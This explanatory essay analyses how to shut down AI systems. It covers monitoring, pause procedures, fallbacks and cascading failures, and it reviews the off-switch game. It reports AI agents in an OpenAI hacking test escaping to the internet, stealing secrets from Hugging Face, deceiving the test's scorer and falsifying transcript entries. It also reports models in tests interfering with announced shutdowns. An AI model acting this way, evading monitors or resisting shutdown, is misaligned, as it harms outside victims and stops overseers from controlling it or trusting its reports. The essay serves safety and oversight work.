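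OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert at 12.03 p.m. on 19 July after detecting unusual activity by accounts connected with the shared service. Agents from a different internal model had entered the service using material left behind by the earlier agents. Staff began stopping the runs at 5.37 p.m., five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In that time, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that raised the alert, and taken control of one of OpenAI's machines. In the first hours of 20 July, responders ended six programs the agents had started, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. They also blocked the test from launching again. Finding every copy of the models took longer, and OpenAI shut down one more version from the same family on 29 July.

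### Where the time went

To apply the time budget to the July attack, we can start the clock at 12.06 a.m. on 8 July, when agents regained the internet. They took the first secret data about 76.5 hours later, which makes that the time to harm, *T*. The alert that led to the stop came about 276 hours after the start, and staff needed another 5.6 hours to begin stopping the runs:

*D* + *W* + *S* ≈ 276 + 5.6 ≈ 282 hours, against *T* ≈ 76.5 hours.

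Detection took 98 per cent of the total time. Even if the shutdown had been triggered at the moment of the alert on 19 July, it would have come more than eight days too late.

The 27 June alert came two weeks before the first theft, so almost any warning window that started then and ended in a stop would have halted the system in time. OpenAI had detected the behaviour early enough, but the alert set no deadline and did not trigger a stop by default.

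### The 30-minute procedure

The procedure that OpenAI announced on 18 August addresses both delays. Small detectors first inspect a model's internal activity at every *token*, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which are slower and use more computing power. The investigators examine what the agent did with its tools, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs such as unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.

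Several stages are necessary because checking every token creates many chances for error. If a run were 100,000 tokens long, a detector that misfired once in ten million tokens would still flag about 1 per cent of harmless runs. The later stages triage flagged cases automatically. OpenAI's announcement gives no false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't tell how many cases reach a person.

The alert is then supposed to go out within half an hour of the system flagging the behaviour, which may be some time after the behaviour began. The paged teams also have a half-hour limit, and are supposed to pause the activity unless they can conclusively rule out a real problem. Checking during a run at least allows the system to flag behaviour before the run ends.

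OpenAI also monitors more of its models' work than it used to. It previously focused on the work it considered riskiest, mainly internal use of its leading models and its largest training runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model had tools. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, considers it basic practice to keep close track of agents' logs (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards success. For Astra, a newer model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities, the requirement covers all use with tools. OpenAI aims to monitor every workload in which a model has tools.

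Monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used to run the monitored models, though the figure varies widely. This is a considerable expense, and a company in a hurry would be tempted to skip monitoring on routine tests such as ExploitGym.

Half an hour is a defensible length for the window. In the earlier window model, suppose again that 5 per cent of alarms are real and engineers take 10 minutes on average to clear a false one. If the mean time to harm is 76.5 hours and the harm is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the best window is about 45 minutes. If a break-in at another company is 1,000 times as bad as an interrupted test, the best window is about 22 minutes. These results rest on a single incident, and a faster AI system would need a shorter window.

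The procedure still depends on the teams answering the page and then following the rule. For now, if nobody answers, the agents keep running. In its technical report, OpenAI says it is working on infrastructure to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds within a short time.

### Would it have stopped the attack?

The next table applies the procedure to the actual timeline. It assumes that the monitoring flags each event immediately, that both half-hour windows run in full, and that people then pause the run. The 19 July alert came from a separate security tool, but the table treats it the same way.

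| Event | Latest pause | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May, 6.24 p.m.: agents reach the internet | 7.24 p.m. | More than 45 days before the first theft from Hugging Face |
| 8 July, 12.06 a.m.: agents reach the internet again | 1.06 a.m. | About 75 hours before the first theft |
| 11 July, 4.35 a.m.: agents finish preparing the first theft | 5.35 a.m. | Nearly an hour after the theft, but over 10 hours before agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
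| 19 July, 12.03 p.m.: agents make unusual use of internal accounts | 1.03 p.m. | 1 hour 40 minutes before agents read 956 stored secrets |

The procedure works well if the monitoring detects the early steps. If it had detected only the final preparation on 11 July, people would have had three minutes' warning. In such a case, an operator has to check the action before it happens. OpenAI offers customers of its coding agent an *auto-review* mode, in which a second model checks risky actions first and either blocks them or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The agents in the hacking test had no such reviewer.

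The new rule's likely effect on the response to the 27 June alert is harder to judge. The alert was accurate, so the rule would have required staff to pause the run, but anyone who thought the activity was normal for a hacking test might well have called it a false positive. The rule would be safer if it defined a false positive as activity within the limits of the task, not as any activity that somebody can explain. OpenAI is drawing up a list of behaviours that require escalation, including attempts to get round boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which were visible in May. The list should leave less to the judgement of whoever is on call.

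The staff acted on 5 July, and the half-hour rule would mainly have added a pause in the tests themselves. The rule doesn't specify when a paused test may resume. The technical report lists approving restoration among the decisions that need a clear owner, but the owner will also need criteria for making that decision.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team "more than a day" before the models breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because agents were on the internet for three days before the theft. But OpenAI tested its own system, and METR did not check the result. OpenAI also used hindsight to improve the monitor it used to review the incident, so that it would better recognise this kind of behaviour. If the deployed system shares those improvements, catching the same attack again is an easy test. A fairer test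 would use attacks that the monitor's designers had never seen.

The monitoring also relies partly on the agents' *chain of thought*, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. In this incident, the agents wrote very openly in their chain of thought about trying to deceive the test's scorer, but other models may be less open. Forlini notes that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that a chain of thought does not always reflect a model's real motives. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce it.

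Records of actions can also be misleading. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified some entries, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. If that is right, engineers who are paged need to check those logs rather than the agents' transcripts, even though the transcripts are more natural to read.

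Paging people a day earlier would have helped only if they had then stopped the run. Staff received an accurate alert on 27 June, two weeks before the theft. The obligation to pause may therefore be the most valuable part of the new procedure, and it requires no computing power.

### Towards shutdown without people

On 10 August, Rep. Greg Casar led dozens of members of Congress in demanding more information about security failures at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). In its reply, which Casar dates to 31 August, OpenAI said that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*. The company had already described the plan in public. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026)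 says responses would be tiered, with a fully autonomous shutdown only for severe problems.

An internal test is a good place to start using automatic stops because no clinics or other customers depend on it. A needless stop there wastes some computing power and a researcher's afternoon, but would be much more disruptive in a public service.

In August, OpenAI was still developing a way to halt all tests of a given type, or all agents of a given kind, across the company. Control Room, its central service for halting jobs, looks like at least part of that system and should make stops much faster.

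OpenAI did not send the logs that Casar had asked for. On 2 September he called the response insufficient and set a new deadline of 15 September. He thought OpenAI had not answered, among other things, whether monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests, as reported. He said no OpenAI document confirms or denies it. This matters for the planned shutdown because a disconnected monitor can't trigger one unless the agents' permissions lapse by default.

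### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has focused more on whether its monitors notice sabotage than on how fast it would stop a system, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. When its monitoring detects suspicious behaviour, it can flag the case, hold up risky actions and alert people. Anthropic tested this with 40 simulated attacks, each over ten trials. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time, 12 sometimes and 20 never. METR also spent three weeks attacking the system and found several unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. OpenAI's August documents give response times but no comparable rate of missed attacks. Under the first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, the company would put further deployment or development on hold, or add other protective measures, if a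 model reached a warning threshold for dangerous abilities before adequate safeguards were ready. It planned to test for such abilities after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, so this commitment concerned decisions about whole models over weeks or months, which is too slow for an agent that is already attacking another company and has to be stopped within minutes.

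## What happens to the systems that depend on an AI when it is switched off?

No customers depended on the tests that OpenAI stopped in July. When a public AI service stops, its work moves to a fallback system. If the fallback can't handle the extra work, it fails too, and its own work moves to whatever systems remain. Power grid engineers have long studied these cascading failures.

### Three power lines

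Suppose three identical lines feed a city, and each can carry 100 megawatts. The city uses 180, so each line carries 60. If one line drops out, the other two carry 90 each and the city still has full power.

Now suppose the city uses 210 megawatts, so each line carries 70, which is still within its capacity. If one line drops out, the other two have to carry 105 each, which overloads them. An overloaded line heats up until its protection disconnects it. When the second line disconnects, the last one has to carry all 210 megawatts and disconnects almost at once. With *n* equal lines, the group can lose one safely only if each normally runs at no more than (*n* − 1)/*n* of its capacity, which is two-thirds for three lines.

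The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), called a system *tightly coupled* if it has so little slack or time between its parts that trouble in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. The lines become tightly coupled somewhere between 180 and 210 megawatts, even though only their load has changed.

Delay also means disconnecting more customers. After the first line is lost, disconnecting 10 megawatts of customers, less than 5 per cent of the city, would save the other two. After the second is lost, saving the last line would require disconnecting 110 megawatts, more than half the city.

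Computers fail in the same way. *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2016), a book by Google engineers, gives the example of a group of servers that handles 1,000 requests a second. When a neighbouring group fails, the first group receives another 200 requests a second, runs short of resources and starts to crash. Soon it handles far fewer than the original 1,000. Programs that get no answer usually try again, which adds to the load.

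### Two blackouts

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. The *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (U.S.–Canada Power System Outage Task Force, 2004) traced the cascade to northern Ohio. At 2.14 p.m. the alarm software of the local utility, FirstEnergy, stopped working, and the operators did not notice. At 3.05 a high-voltage line sagged into a tree and disconnected, although it was carrying less than half its rated load. Two more lines hit trees at 3.32 and 3.41, each more heavily loaded because of the earlier losses. Smaller lines then took up the power and failed too. At 4.06 another major line, Sammis–Star, disconnected, and from then on nobody could have stopped the cascade. By 4.13 it was over, and more than 500 generating units had shut down.

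The operators had an hour between the first of these line failures and the point when the cascade could no longer be stopped. The cascade then took seven minutes. According to the task force, disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts of customers around Cleveland and Akron before 4.06 might have prevented the blackout, which cut off about 61,800 megawatts, but nobody ordered it. Neighbouring control rooms telephoned with signs of trouble, but the operators trusted their own system for too long because it was raising no alarms.

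The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 ran much faster. An expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its factual report, *Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, that October. The problem was excessive voltage. Power on the grid began to oscillate at 12.03 p.m. and again at 12.19. Each time, operators brought the oscillations under control within minutes, partly by reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France, but these measures also raised the voltage. Shortly after 12.32 the voltage climbed quickly, and generators began disconnecting, many of them to protect themselves. Each loss pushed the voltage higher, so more generators disconnected. The first large loss of generation came at 12.32 and 57 seconds. The main links to France disconnected 24 seconds later, and within another three seconds the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal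 had collapsed.

The operators had half an hour from the first oscillation, but they spent it on a problem they seemed to be solving. Once the voltage began its final climb, they had little more than a minute. The Spanish government's inquiry found that the grid operator had asked for a gas plant in the south to help control the voltage, but the plant could not have been ready until about 2 p.m.

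### Small cuts that prevent large ones

When demand for electricity exceeds supply, the frequency of the grid's alternating current falls below its normal value, which in Europe is 50 cycles a second. Automatic *load shedding* then disconnects some customers so that the rest keep their power. EU rules for the continental grid require the first cut, of at least 5 per cent of demand, by the time the frequency reaches 49 cycles a second. Further cuts follow only if the frequency keeps falling. The full scheme must have at least six steps, none larger than 10 per cent of demand, and should have removed roughly 45 per cent by the time the frequency reaches 48.

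Disconnecting some customers to keep the rest supplied worked on 4 November 2006, when the European grid broke into three parts and the western part ran short of power. Automatic equipment disconnected about 17,000 megawatts of demand, which affected some 15 million households. Everyone else stayed connected, and supply was back to normal within two hours.

In Iberia, load shedding started in the last seconds but could not prevent the grid from collapsing. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage, and the voltage was already too high. A staged response prepared for one kind of failure can be useless or harmful in another, and a response that is triggered within a second leaves no time to determine which kind is happening.

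An AI provider faces the simpler problem of a capacity shortage. If its fallback model can handle only 60 per cent of the usual requests, sending it all of them may make it fail for everyone. The provider should decide beforehand which 40 per cent to turn away, and start turning them away before the fallback slows down. It also has to tell those customers' software not to keep retrying.

Fallbacks staffed by people can be overloaded too. Suppose the clinics' telephone line has ten clerks, and an order takes six minutes. They can take 100 orders an hour, so if all two hundred clinics ring at 3.01 p.m., the last caller waits about two hours, and longer if clinics that give up ring again. The company could avoid much of this delay by giving each clinic a time to call and keeping two clerks free for urgent medicines.

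### Who needs notice, and who goes first

A dependent can often begin switching to its fallback after the shutdown, as long as it finishes before the missing service causes harm. The notice it needs is therefore

time to switch to the fallback − time it can do without the service,

or nothing if the result is negative. The figures in the table are invented.

| Dependent | Can do without the AI for | Time to switch | Notice needed |
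|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital pump whose dose an AI adjusts | 10 seconds | 5 minutes, for a nurse to arrive | About 5 minutes |
| Card-fraud screening | 1 minute | 5 seconds, to fixed rules | None |
| The clinics' ordering agents | 1 day | 30 minutes, to staff the telephones | None |
| A supermarket chain's delivery planning | 12 hours | 2 days, to bring back human planners | 36 hours |
| A homework tutor | Several days | 1 day, to find another | None |

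The pump will have problems first, but the supermarket chain needs far more notice. Its shelves will be full when the AI stops and will empty over the following days while the chain looks for people who remember how to plan deliveries.

Neither should count on getting its notice in an emergency. It would be better for the pump to switch instantly, for instance by returning to the last dose a doctor set. The supermarket could have a few staff keep practising delivery planning. If it has no such staff, the provider might leave the AI running for 36 hours with fewer powers, drafting delivery plans for people to approve. That is reasonable if the danger lies in a power the AI has already lost, such as access to payments, but not if the plans may be faulty and nobody left at the supermarket can judge them.

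Warning dependent systems before a shutdown prolongs the danger without making them safer if they already have a working fallback or could not prepare one in time. A day's warning would only make the shutdown more convenient for the clinics, and the agents would keep running during that day.

When a provider can choose the order, it should first cut the connections whose loss would remove the most danger and do the least harm. Agents that can spend money on advertising would go before agents that summarise hospital notes. Homework tutors could also go early, even if they are harmless, because shutting them down frees capacity for the fallback. Grid operators often try to spare circuits that supply hospitals, but an AI provider can't simply exempt a hospital, since a faulty AI may do its worst damage there. A connection that is both dangerous and vital needs a fallback that takes over within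 seconds. Without one, somebody has to decide quickly whether leaving the AI connected would do more harm than cutting it off.

All of this assumes that organisations know which of their systems depend on which models. Darren Guccione, chief executive of the security firm Keeper Security, advises them in ITPro to list the models they use and the processes, data and systems connected to each one. He expects small companies to have the most trouble, because they tend to rely on the same few models. Many organisations are not ready to stop even their own agents. The software company Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79 per cent lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60 per cent it had forecast. Kiteworks sells security products, so it has an interest in alarming results, and the survey question didn't cover fallbacks.

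### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 is the best-documented sudden loss of a leading model. The government had barred only foreign nationals from the two models, wherever they lived and including Anthropic's own employees, but Anthropic cut off everybody. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A provider that wants to restrict a service to fewer users before shutting it down needs a way to tell those users apart in advance.

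Accounts differ on how much notice Anthropic had. The company received the written order at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), more than four hours after the telephone call that reportedly gave it 90 minutes. A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that nobody had mentioned a national security threat before the demand. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. Both sources are anonymous and have a side to defend, but their accounts could both be true if officials made the request without mentioning national security.

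Customers may have had no warning. Anthropic's status notice, in a list kept by IsDown, appeared at 8.50 p.m. and announced a suspension that had already happened. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice showing that Anthropic also had to ask Amazon's cloud business to revoke access.

The effect of the shutdown depended on how people used Fable 5. *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, published on the Estonian site am.ee, reproduces Anthropic's message to developers. New sessions in Anthropic's own products opened with the user's default model or with Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Existing Fable 5 sessions ended with an error, and requests from other companies' software failed. People using Anthropic's products therefore had a fallback within moments, but businesses that had built Fable 5 into their software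 had one only if they had prepared it in advance.

Some businesses had a fallback. Cosmic, which sells content-management software, rerouted customers' agents to Opus 4.8, according to its *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*. Sean McDonnell, a British business owner, lost access mid-project but had a backup plan, Cheong and Applegate report in *UK founder loses access to Anthropic's Fable 5 mid-project*. Others went back to older Claude models or to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which The Next Web considered a significant downgrade for coding-heavy work.

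The strongest complaint came from computer security, where about 100 leaders called for the ban to be reversed, arguing that it weakened defenders while a Chinese competitor filled the gap (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). In India, the software executive Ashish Tandon told Business Standard that people could no longer assume the best technology would stay available to anyone who pays for it (*Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence*).

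These reports describe inconvenience, lost capability and lost confidence. None describes a hospital, bank or factory that stopped working. But Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so nobody had had time to dismiss the staff who used to do its work. Losing a model after three years would be a much harder test of the systems that depend on it.

There is also no good evidence that the displaced users overloaded the fallback, Opus 4.8. It began producing more errors at about 10 p.m. on 12 June, just as users were losing Fable 5. On 16 June, about 10 per cent of requests to it failed for almost two hours, according to the status record copied in Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #4692* (2026), and Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports another 42 minutes of trouble that night. But Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports 43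 minutes of similar trouble on 6 June, before Fable 5 was available to the public. None of these notices lists the suspension as a cause. Figures for the number of requests to Opus 4.8 before and after the evening of 12 June would probably show whether displaced users overloaded it.

The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on the evening of 30 June, 18 days after the withdrawal. Fable 5 returned the next day, but for the first week subscribers could use only half of their usual weekly allowance on it. Cosmic left rerouted agents on Opus 4.8 until customers chose to switch back, which spared them a second abrupt change.

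Anthropic also made the fallback part of normal service. When the new filter blocks a request to Fable 5, the system tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. The filter often blocks harmless requests, so the fallback runs regularly, and Anthropic will probably notice quickly if it stops working.

A more capable replacement can still fail people or systems that relied on exactly how the original model behaved. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning, after more than a year of use. OpenAI considered the new model better, but many users had built their routines around the old one or grown attached to its manner. They protested, and within about a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before retiring the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

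### Keeping another model ready

Aaron Scher, an AI governance researcher, proposed in 2024 that regulators require AI companies to prepare in advance to switch to a fallback. He called the idea *safe fallback* and compared it to the rule that hospitals need a backup power supply. He argues that developers shut down their systems too rarely because others bear much of the harm, and that a tested fallback gives developers less reason to hesitate because it makes shutdown less disruptive.

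Each fallback would be specific to one AI system and one use. In Scher's example, OpenAI receives credible reports that copies of GPT-5 are conspiring to launch a cyberattack, while customers are using the same model to defend their networks. OpenAI notifies those customers and immediately sends their requests to GPT-4, rewording the instructions to suit the older model. It also tightens its filters, and the customers put human security experts on call. The companies have planned and rehearsed all of this in advance. GPT-5 returns only after they have analysed the threat and fixed its cause.

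The costs are considerable. Services that can't pause for even a few seconds may need idle computers with the fallback already loaded. Somebody also has to test how much worse the older model performs in each use. Scher wants a legal requirement because otherwise a careful company would pay for all this while a careless competitor did not, but he leaves open how large the burden would be and how many companies should bear it.

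He had thought about the idea for only about 15 hours and did not know how it compared with other priorities. He also warned that if several generations of models turned out to be untrustworthy, going back to a safe one could mean losing a great deal of ability, and that an older model may share the newer one's faults. The scheme works mainly while AI systems run on servers that people control. If dangerous systems had already spread elsewhere, it could only deny them help from the controlled models and make closing whole data centres less disruptive.

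I think the proposal is right that the provider should pay. The clinics can't build a substitute for a language model, but its provider usually still has last year's version. The Fable 5 suspension also suggests a modest first step, which is to let each customer name a second model in advance. Anthropic had an automatic switch to another model for its own products, but not for requests from other companies' software. Some customers would rightly choose to have their software stop instead, because a weaker model that continues a delicate task can do more damage than an error message.

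### Could people still do the work?

If no AI system is trustworthy, the fallback has to be simpler software or people. A proposal for chemical plants would require operators to run a unit without AI for 72 hours, within agreed error limits, to prove that people can take over. It distinguishes real fallbacks, which staff have practised, from fake ones, which consist only of a written plan to "switch to manual".

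A plant would first have to write down the conditions for removing the AI from control, such as corrupted sensor data, unstable adjustments, or an operator's sense that its advice does not match what the equipment is doing. Console operators could then switch it off without asking a distant AI team, and the shift supervisor would decide how long it stayed off. The plant would set a target for reaching stable manual control, perhaps 30 minutes, and check whether its staff met it. It would also list the tools that staff would lose with the AI, such as sorted alarms and suggested settings, so that they knew before an emergency what would be missing. When the AI was switched back on, it would only give advice while people ran the unit, until the plant had compared its advice with their decisions.

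The proposal illustrates this with an imaginary distillation column that an AI has helped run for three years. When the operators switch the AI off, the alarm list fills up and a junior operator realises that she has never run the column without the AI. The operators expect to stabilise the column in 15 to 30 minutes, but it could take much longer. Because the exercise is invented, it shows what to look for in a drill but isn't evidence about real plants.

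The proposal acknowledges that in most documented plants, AI only advises, and the emergency shutdown systems work without it. One exception was in Japan, where Yokogawa and the chemicals company JSR let an AI directly control part of a plant for 35 days, with the separate safety systems still in place. No study has measured loss of skill across AI-assisted chemical plants, and the proposal does not work out whether the drills would be worth their cost, which probably varies by industry.

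An annual 72-hour drill may be affordable where the staff are still there. It takes up less than 1 per cent of the year, so a unit that produced a fifth less during the drill would lose under 0.2 per cent of its yearly output. The drill itself carries some risk, and it costs far more if the company has to keep people on its payroll who otherwise have little to do.

The more serious objection to relying on people is the loss of skill that Harel noted, which weakens the fallback as dependence grows. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. Their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls had held up fairly well, even though they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising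 a failed instrument. This is a problem for the fallback because people usually take over from an AI when something has gone wrong and they need to work out what.

Skill may also fade quickly. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared periods a few months apart and did not assign patients at random, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall.

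Practice should slow the decline in skills, but a drill that everyone expects, in which the missing AI is the only problem, mostly exercises the skills that last anyway. Drills should include a hidden fault for people to diagnose. Some work never had a manual version. No bank could hire enough clerks to check every card payment before the customer leaves the shop, so its fallback has to be fixed rules and a lower spending limit.

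The clinics' case is easier, because people ordered medical supplies by telephone for decades. The company could switch its agents off for one unannounced day each quarter, give one clinic a wrong stock list, and check how many urgent orders go out by noon and whether anybody notices the mistake.

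## Does notice of a shutdown give the AI system a chance to prevent it?

A drill can come unannounced, but people expect notice before a real withdrawal. The clinics' agents read the clinics' mail, so any warning to the clinics is likely to reach the agents too. This matters only if an agent has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, and there is an old argument that an agent with almost any goal has one.

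An agent whose only goal is to deliver as many orders as possible has a reason to stay on, even without a survival instinct, because it delivers nothing once it is off. The same would be true if its goal were to prove theorems or sell shoes. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats co-author Stuart Russell's line that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". With notice, such an agent knows when it will be shut down and has time to try to prevent it.

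The argument that an AI system would try to prevent its shutdown needs more assumptions than it seems to. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have several goals. If one of them is to respect what people want, staying on against their wishes serves some of its goals and harms others, and whether it resists depends on how much weight each has. An agent with any concern for human welfare would also have a strong reason to stop if carrying on would lead to a catastrophe.

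In recent tests, current models usually stopped when told to, but some interfered with an announced shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that none of the seven models it tested complied every time. Thorstad considers such results weak evidence that models would resist a shutdown whose purpose is clear, because clearer instructions, or an explanation of the reason, have removed the interference in three leading models. But the tests may miss the most relevant risk, which is that a system given notice would use the time to keep its operator from ever requesting the shutdown. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that their test begins when the request arrives, so an agent that prevented the request would get a perfect score.

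### More notice, more openings

Suppose, purely for illustration, that openings to interfere arise at random at an average rate of *r* = 0.1 an hour, or one every ten hours. The chance of at least one opening during *t* hours' notice is

1 − e^(−*rt*).

Half an hour's notice gives a chance of about 5 per cent, and 24 hours' notice about 91 per cent.

If the agent could exploit only one opening in a hundred, the risk over 24 hours would be about 2 per cent. But the clinics have two hundred agents. If each had its own openings just as often, there would be about ten openings in half an hour, and exploiting one might be enough to keep the service running.

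Secrecy also has limits, because it protects people only from an agent that would start to interfere on learning of a particular shutdown. An agent already set on staying in service could act before any announcement. At 0.1 opportunities an hour, it would have about 72 in an ordinary month.

Dependents that need a long time to prepare are the hardest to accommodate. The supermarket chain needed 36 hours' notice, and at this rate an opening would be about 97 per cent likely to arise in that time. To reduce that likelihood to 5 per cent without shortening the notice, the provider would have to limit openings to about one a month.

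The provider also can't easily warn those who depend on the agents without the agents finding out. Any agent that can browse the web can read a public notice of a model's retirement. Even a clinic that puts nothing in writing may reveal the shutdown, for instance if it orders three months of gloves by telephone and the agents see the confirmation.

### A machine with a reason to wait

The conflict would disappear if the machine gained nothing by staying on against people's wishes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe such a machine in a simple game. Its goal is to benefit a particular person, and it is considering an action that would be worth *U* to her, but it doesn't know *U*, which may be negative. It can act without asking, which includes disabling its off switch, it can switch itself off, or it can propose the action and wait while she decides whether to press the switch. The table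 gives the payoff, which is the same for both of them.

| The machine's choice | She lets it go ahead | She presses the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Propose the action and wait | *U* | 0 |
| Act without asking | *U* | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

If the human judges her own interests correctly, she presses the switch only when *U*, the value to her of the machine's proposed action, is negative. By waiting for her decision, the machine avoids harmful actions without losing the benefit of good ones.

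*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) illustrates this with an example from Russell. An AI assistant is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel, whose value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, there is a 60 per cent chance that she approves, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18 on average.

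More generally, let the machine believe that the action is good with probability *p* and would then bring an average benefit *g*, and that otherwise it would do an average harm *h*. Compared with its best alternative, waiting gains it

min{*pg*, (1 − *p*)*h*}.

For the hotel, the gain is the smaller of 0.6 × 30 and 0.4 × 20, which is 8. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine gives both a good and a bad outcome some probability. Notice of a shutdown gives a machine like this useful information about what people want, and a provider could safely send it days ahead.

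Whether a machine has reason to let a person switch it off depends partly on that person's judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler has no idea, so it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. A machine that is certain of its goal has a reason to bypass anyone it expects to make mistakes. Designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because a machine that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants chooses worse actions, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

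The game also has only one decision, and the person is the machine's only source of information about *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if other sources were available, a machine might do better to disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. A long warning window would give it time to do so.

### Why it might not wait

Neth doubts that a machine would always value what it could learn by waiting. If it gives extra weight to the worst case, as many people do, it may prefer to avoid new evidence, because evidence can mislead. It may also doubt that it will draw the right conclusions from what it learns. No realistic machine can count on updating perfectly, because that takes too much computation, and even a small doubt can sometimes make refusing free information the better choice.

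Human answers can mislead as well. Suppose the hotel's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is now worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5. But if there is a probability *ε* that her answer is the opposite of what she really prefers, because the assistant mishears her or she deceives herself, asking is worth only

40.5 − 41*ε*.

Once *ε* exceeds about 1.2 per cent, the assistant does better by booking without asking. In the earlier example, where it was much less confident that Alice would like the hotel, it would have kept asking until errors reached about 31 per cent. A more confident machine therefore stops deferring at a lower rate of human error.

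Neth argues that even if the assistant is right to ignore an unreliable answer, this is reassuring only if it started with sensible beliefs about Alice. The off-switch game was appealing because designers would not have to specify human preferences correctly, but now they have to specify the machine's initial beliefs about those preferences correctly, which is presumably just as hard.

A staged shutdown makes the human signal even less reliable. In the invented company with 10,000 runs a day, only 8 per cent of alarms were real, so a system that knew this figure would have reason to think a stop was probably a mistake. The default on expiry is less reliable still, because it stops the system when nobody has decided anything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the stop is unrelated to the value of the action, as a lightning strike would be, waiting is never better than the best alternative.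 Although the default protects people when a page goes unanswered, it therefore removes the system's reason to defer. This is not an argument against the default, but it means the stop has to work without the system's cooperation.

Thorstad is more optimistic about an explicit shutdown request from people. He argues that such a request is evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, and that people can strengthen this evidence by saying how worried they are. This favours giving reasons in the notice, but a hostile agent would also learn from them what its monitors had detected.

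A machine does not always become more willing to stop when people are better informed. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the off-switch game to cases in which the person and the machine each know things the other doesn't. In these cases, a machine sometimes avoids shutdown even if it shares the goals of a perfectly rational person, and letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make it defer less.

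### An agent with no preference about when it stops

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a different kind of agent, which is meant to accept shutdown even if its goals are wrong and it doesn't care what people want. It would have preferences only between outcomes in which shutdown comes at the same time. If its goal were to make paperclips, it would prefer making ten before a noon shutdown to making only five. But it would have no preference between any outcome that ends at noon and any that ends at midnight.

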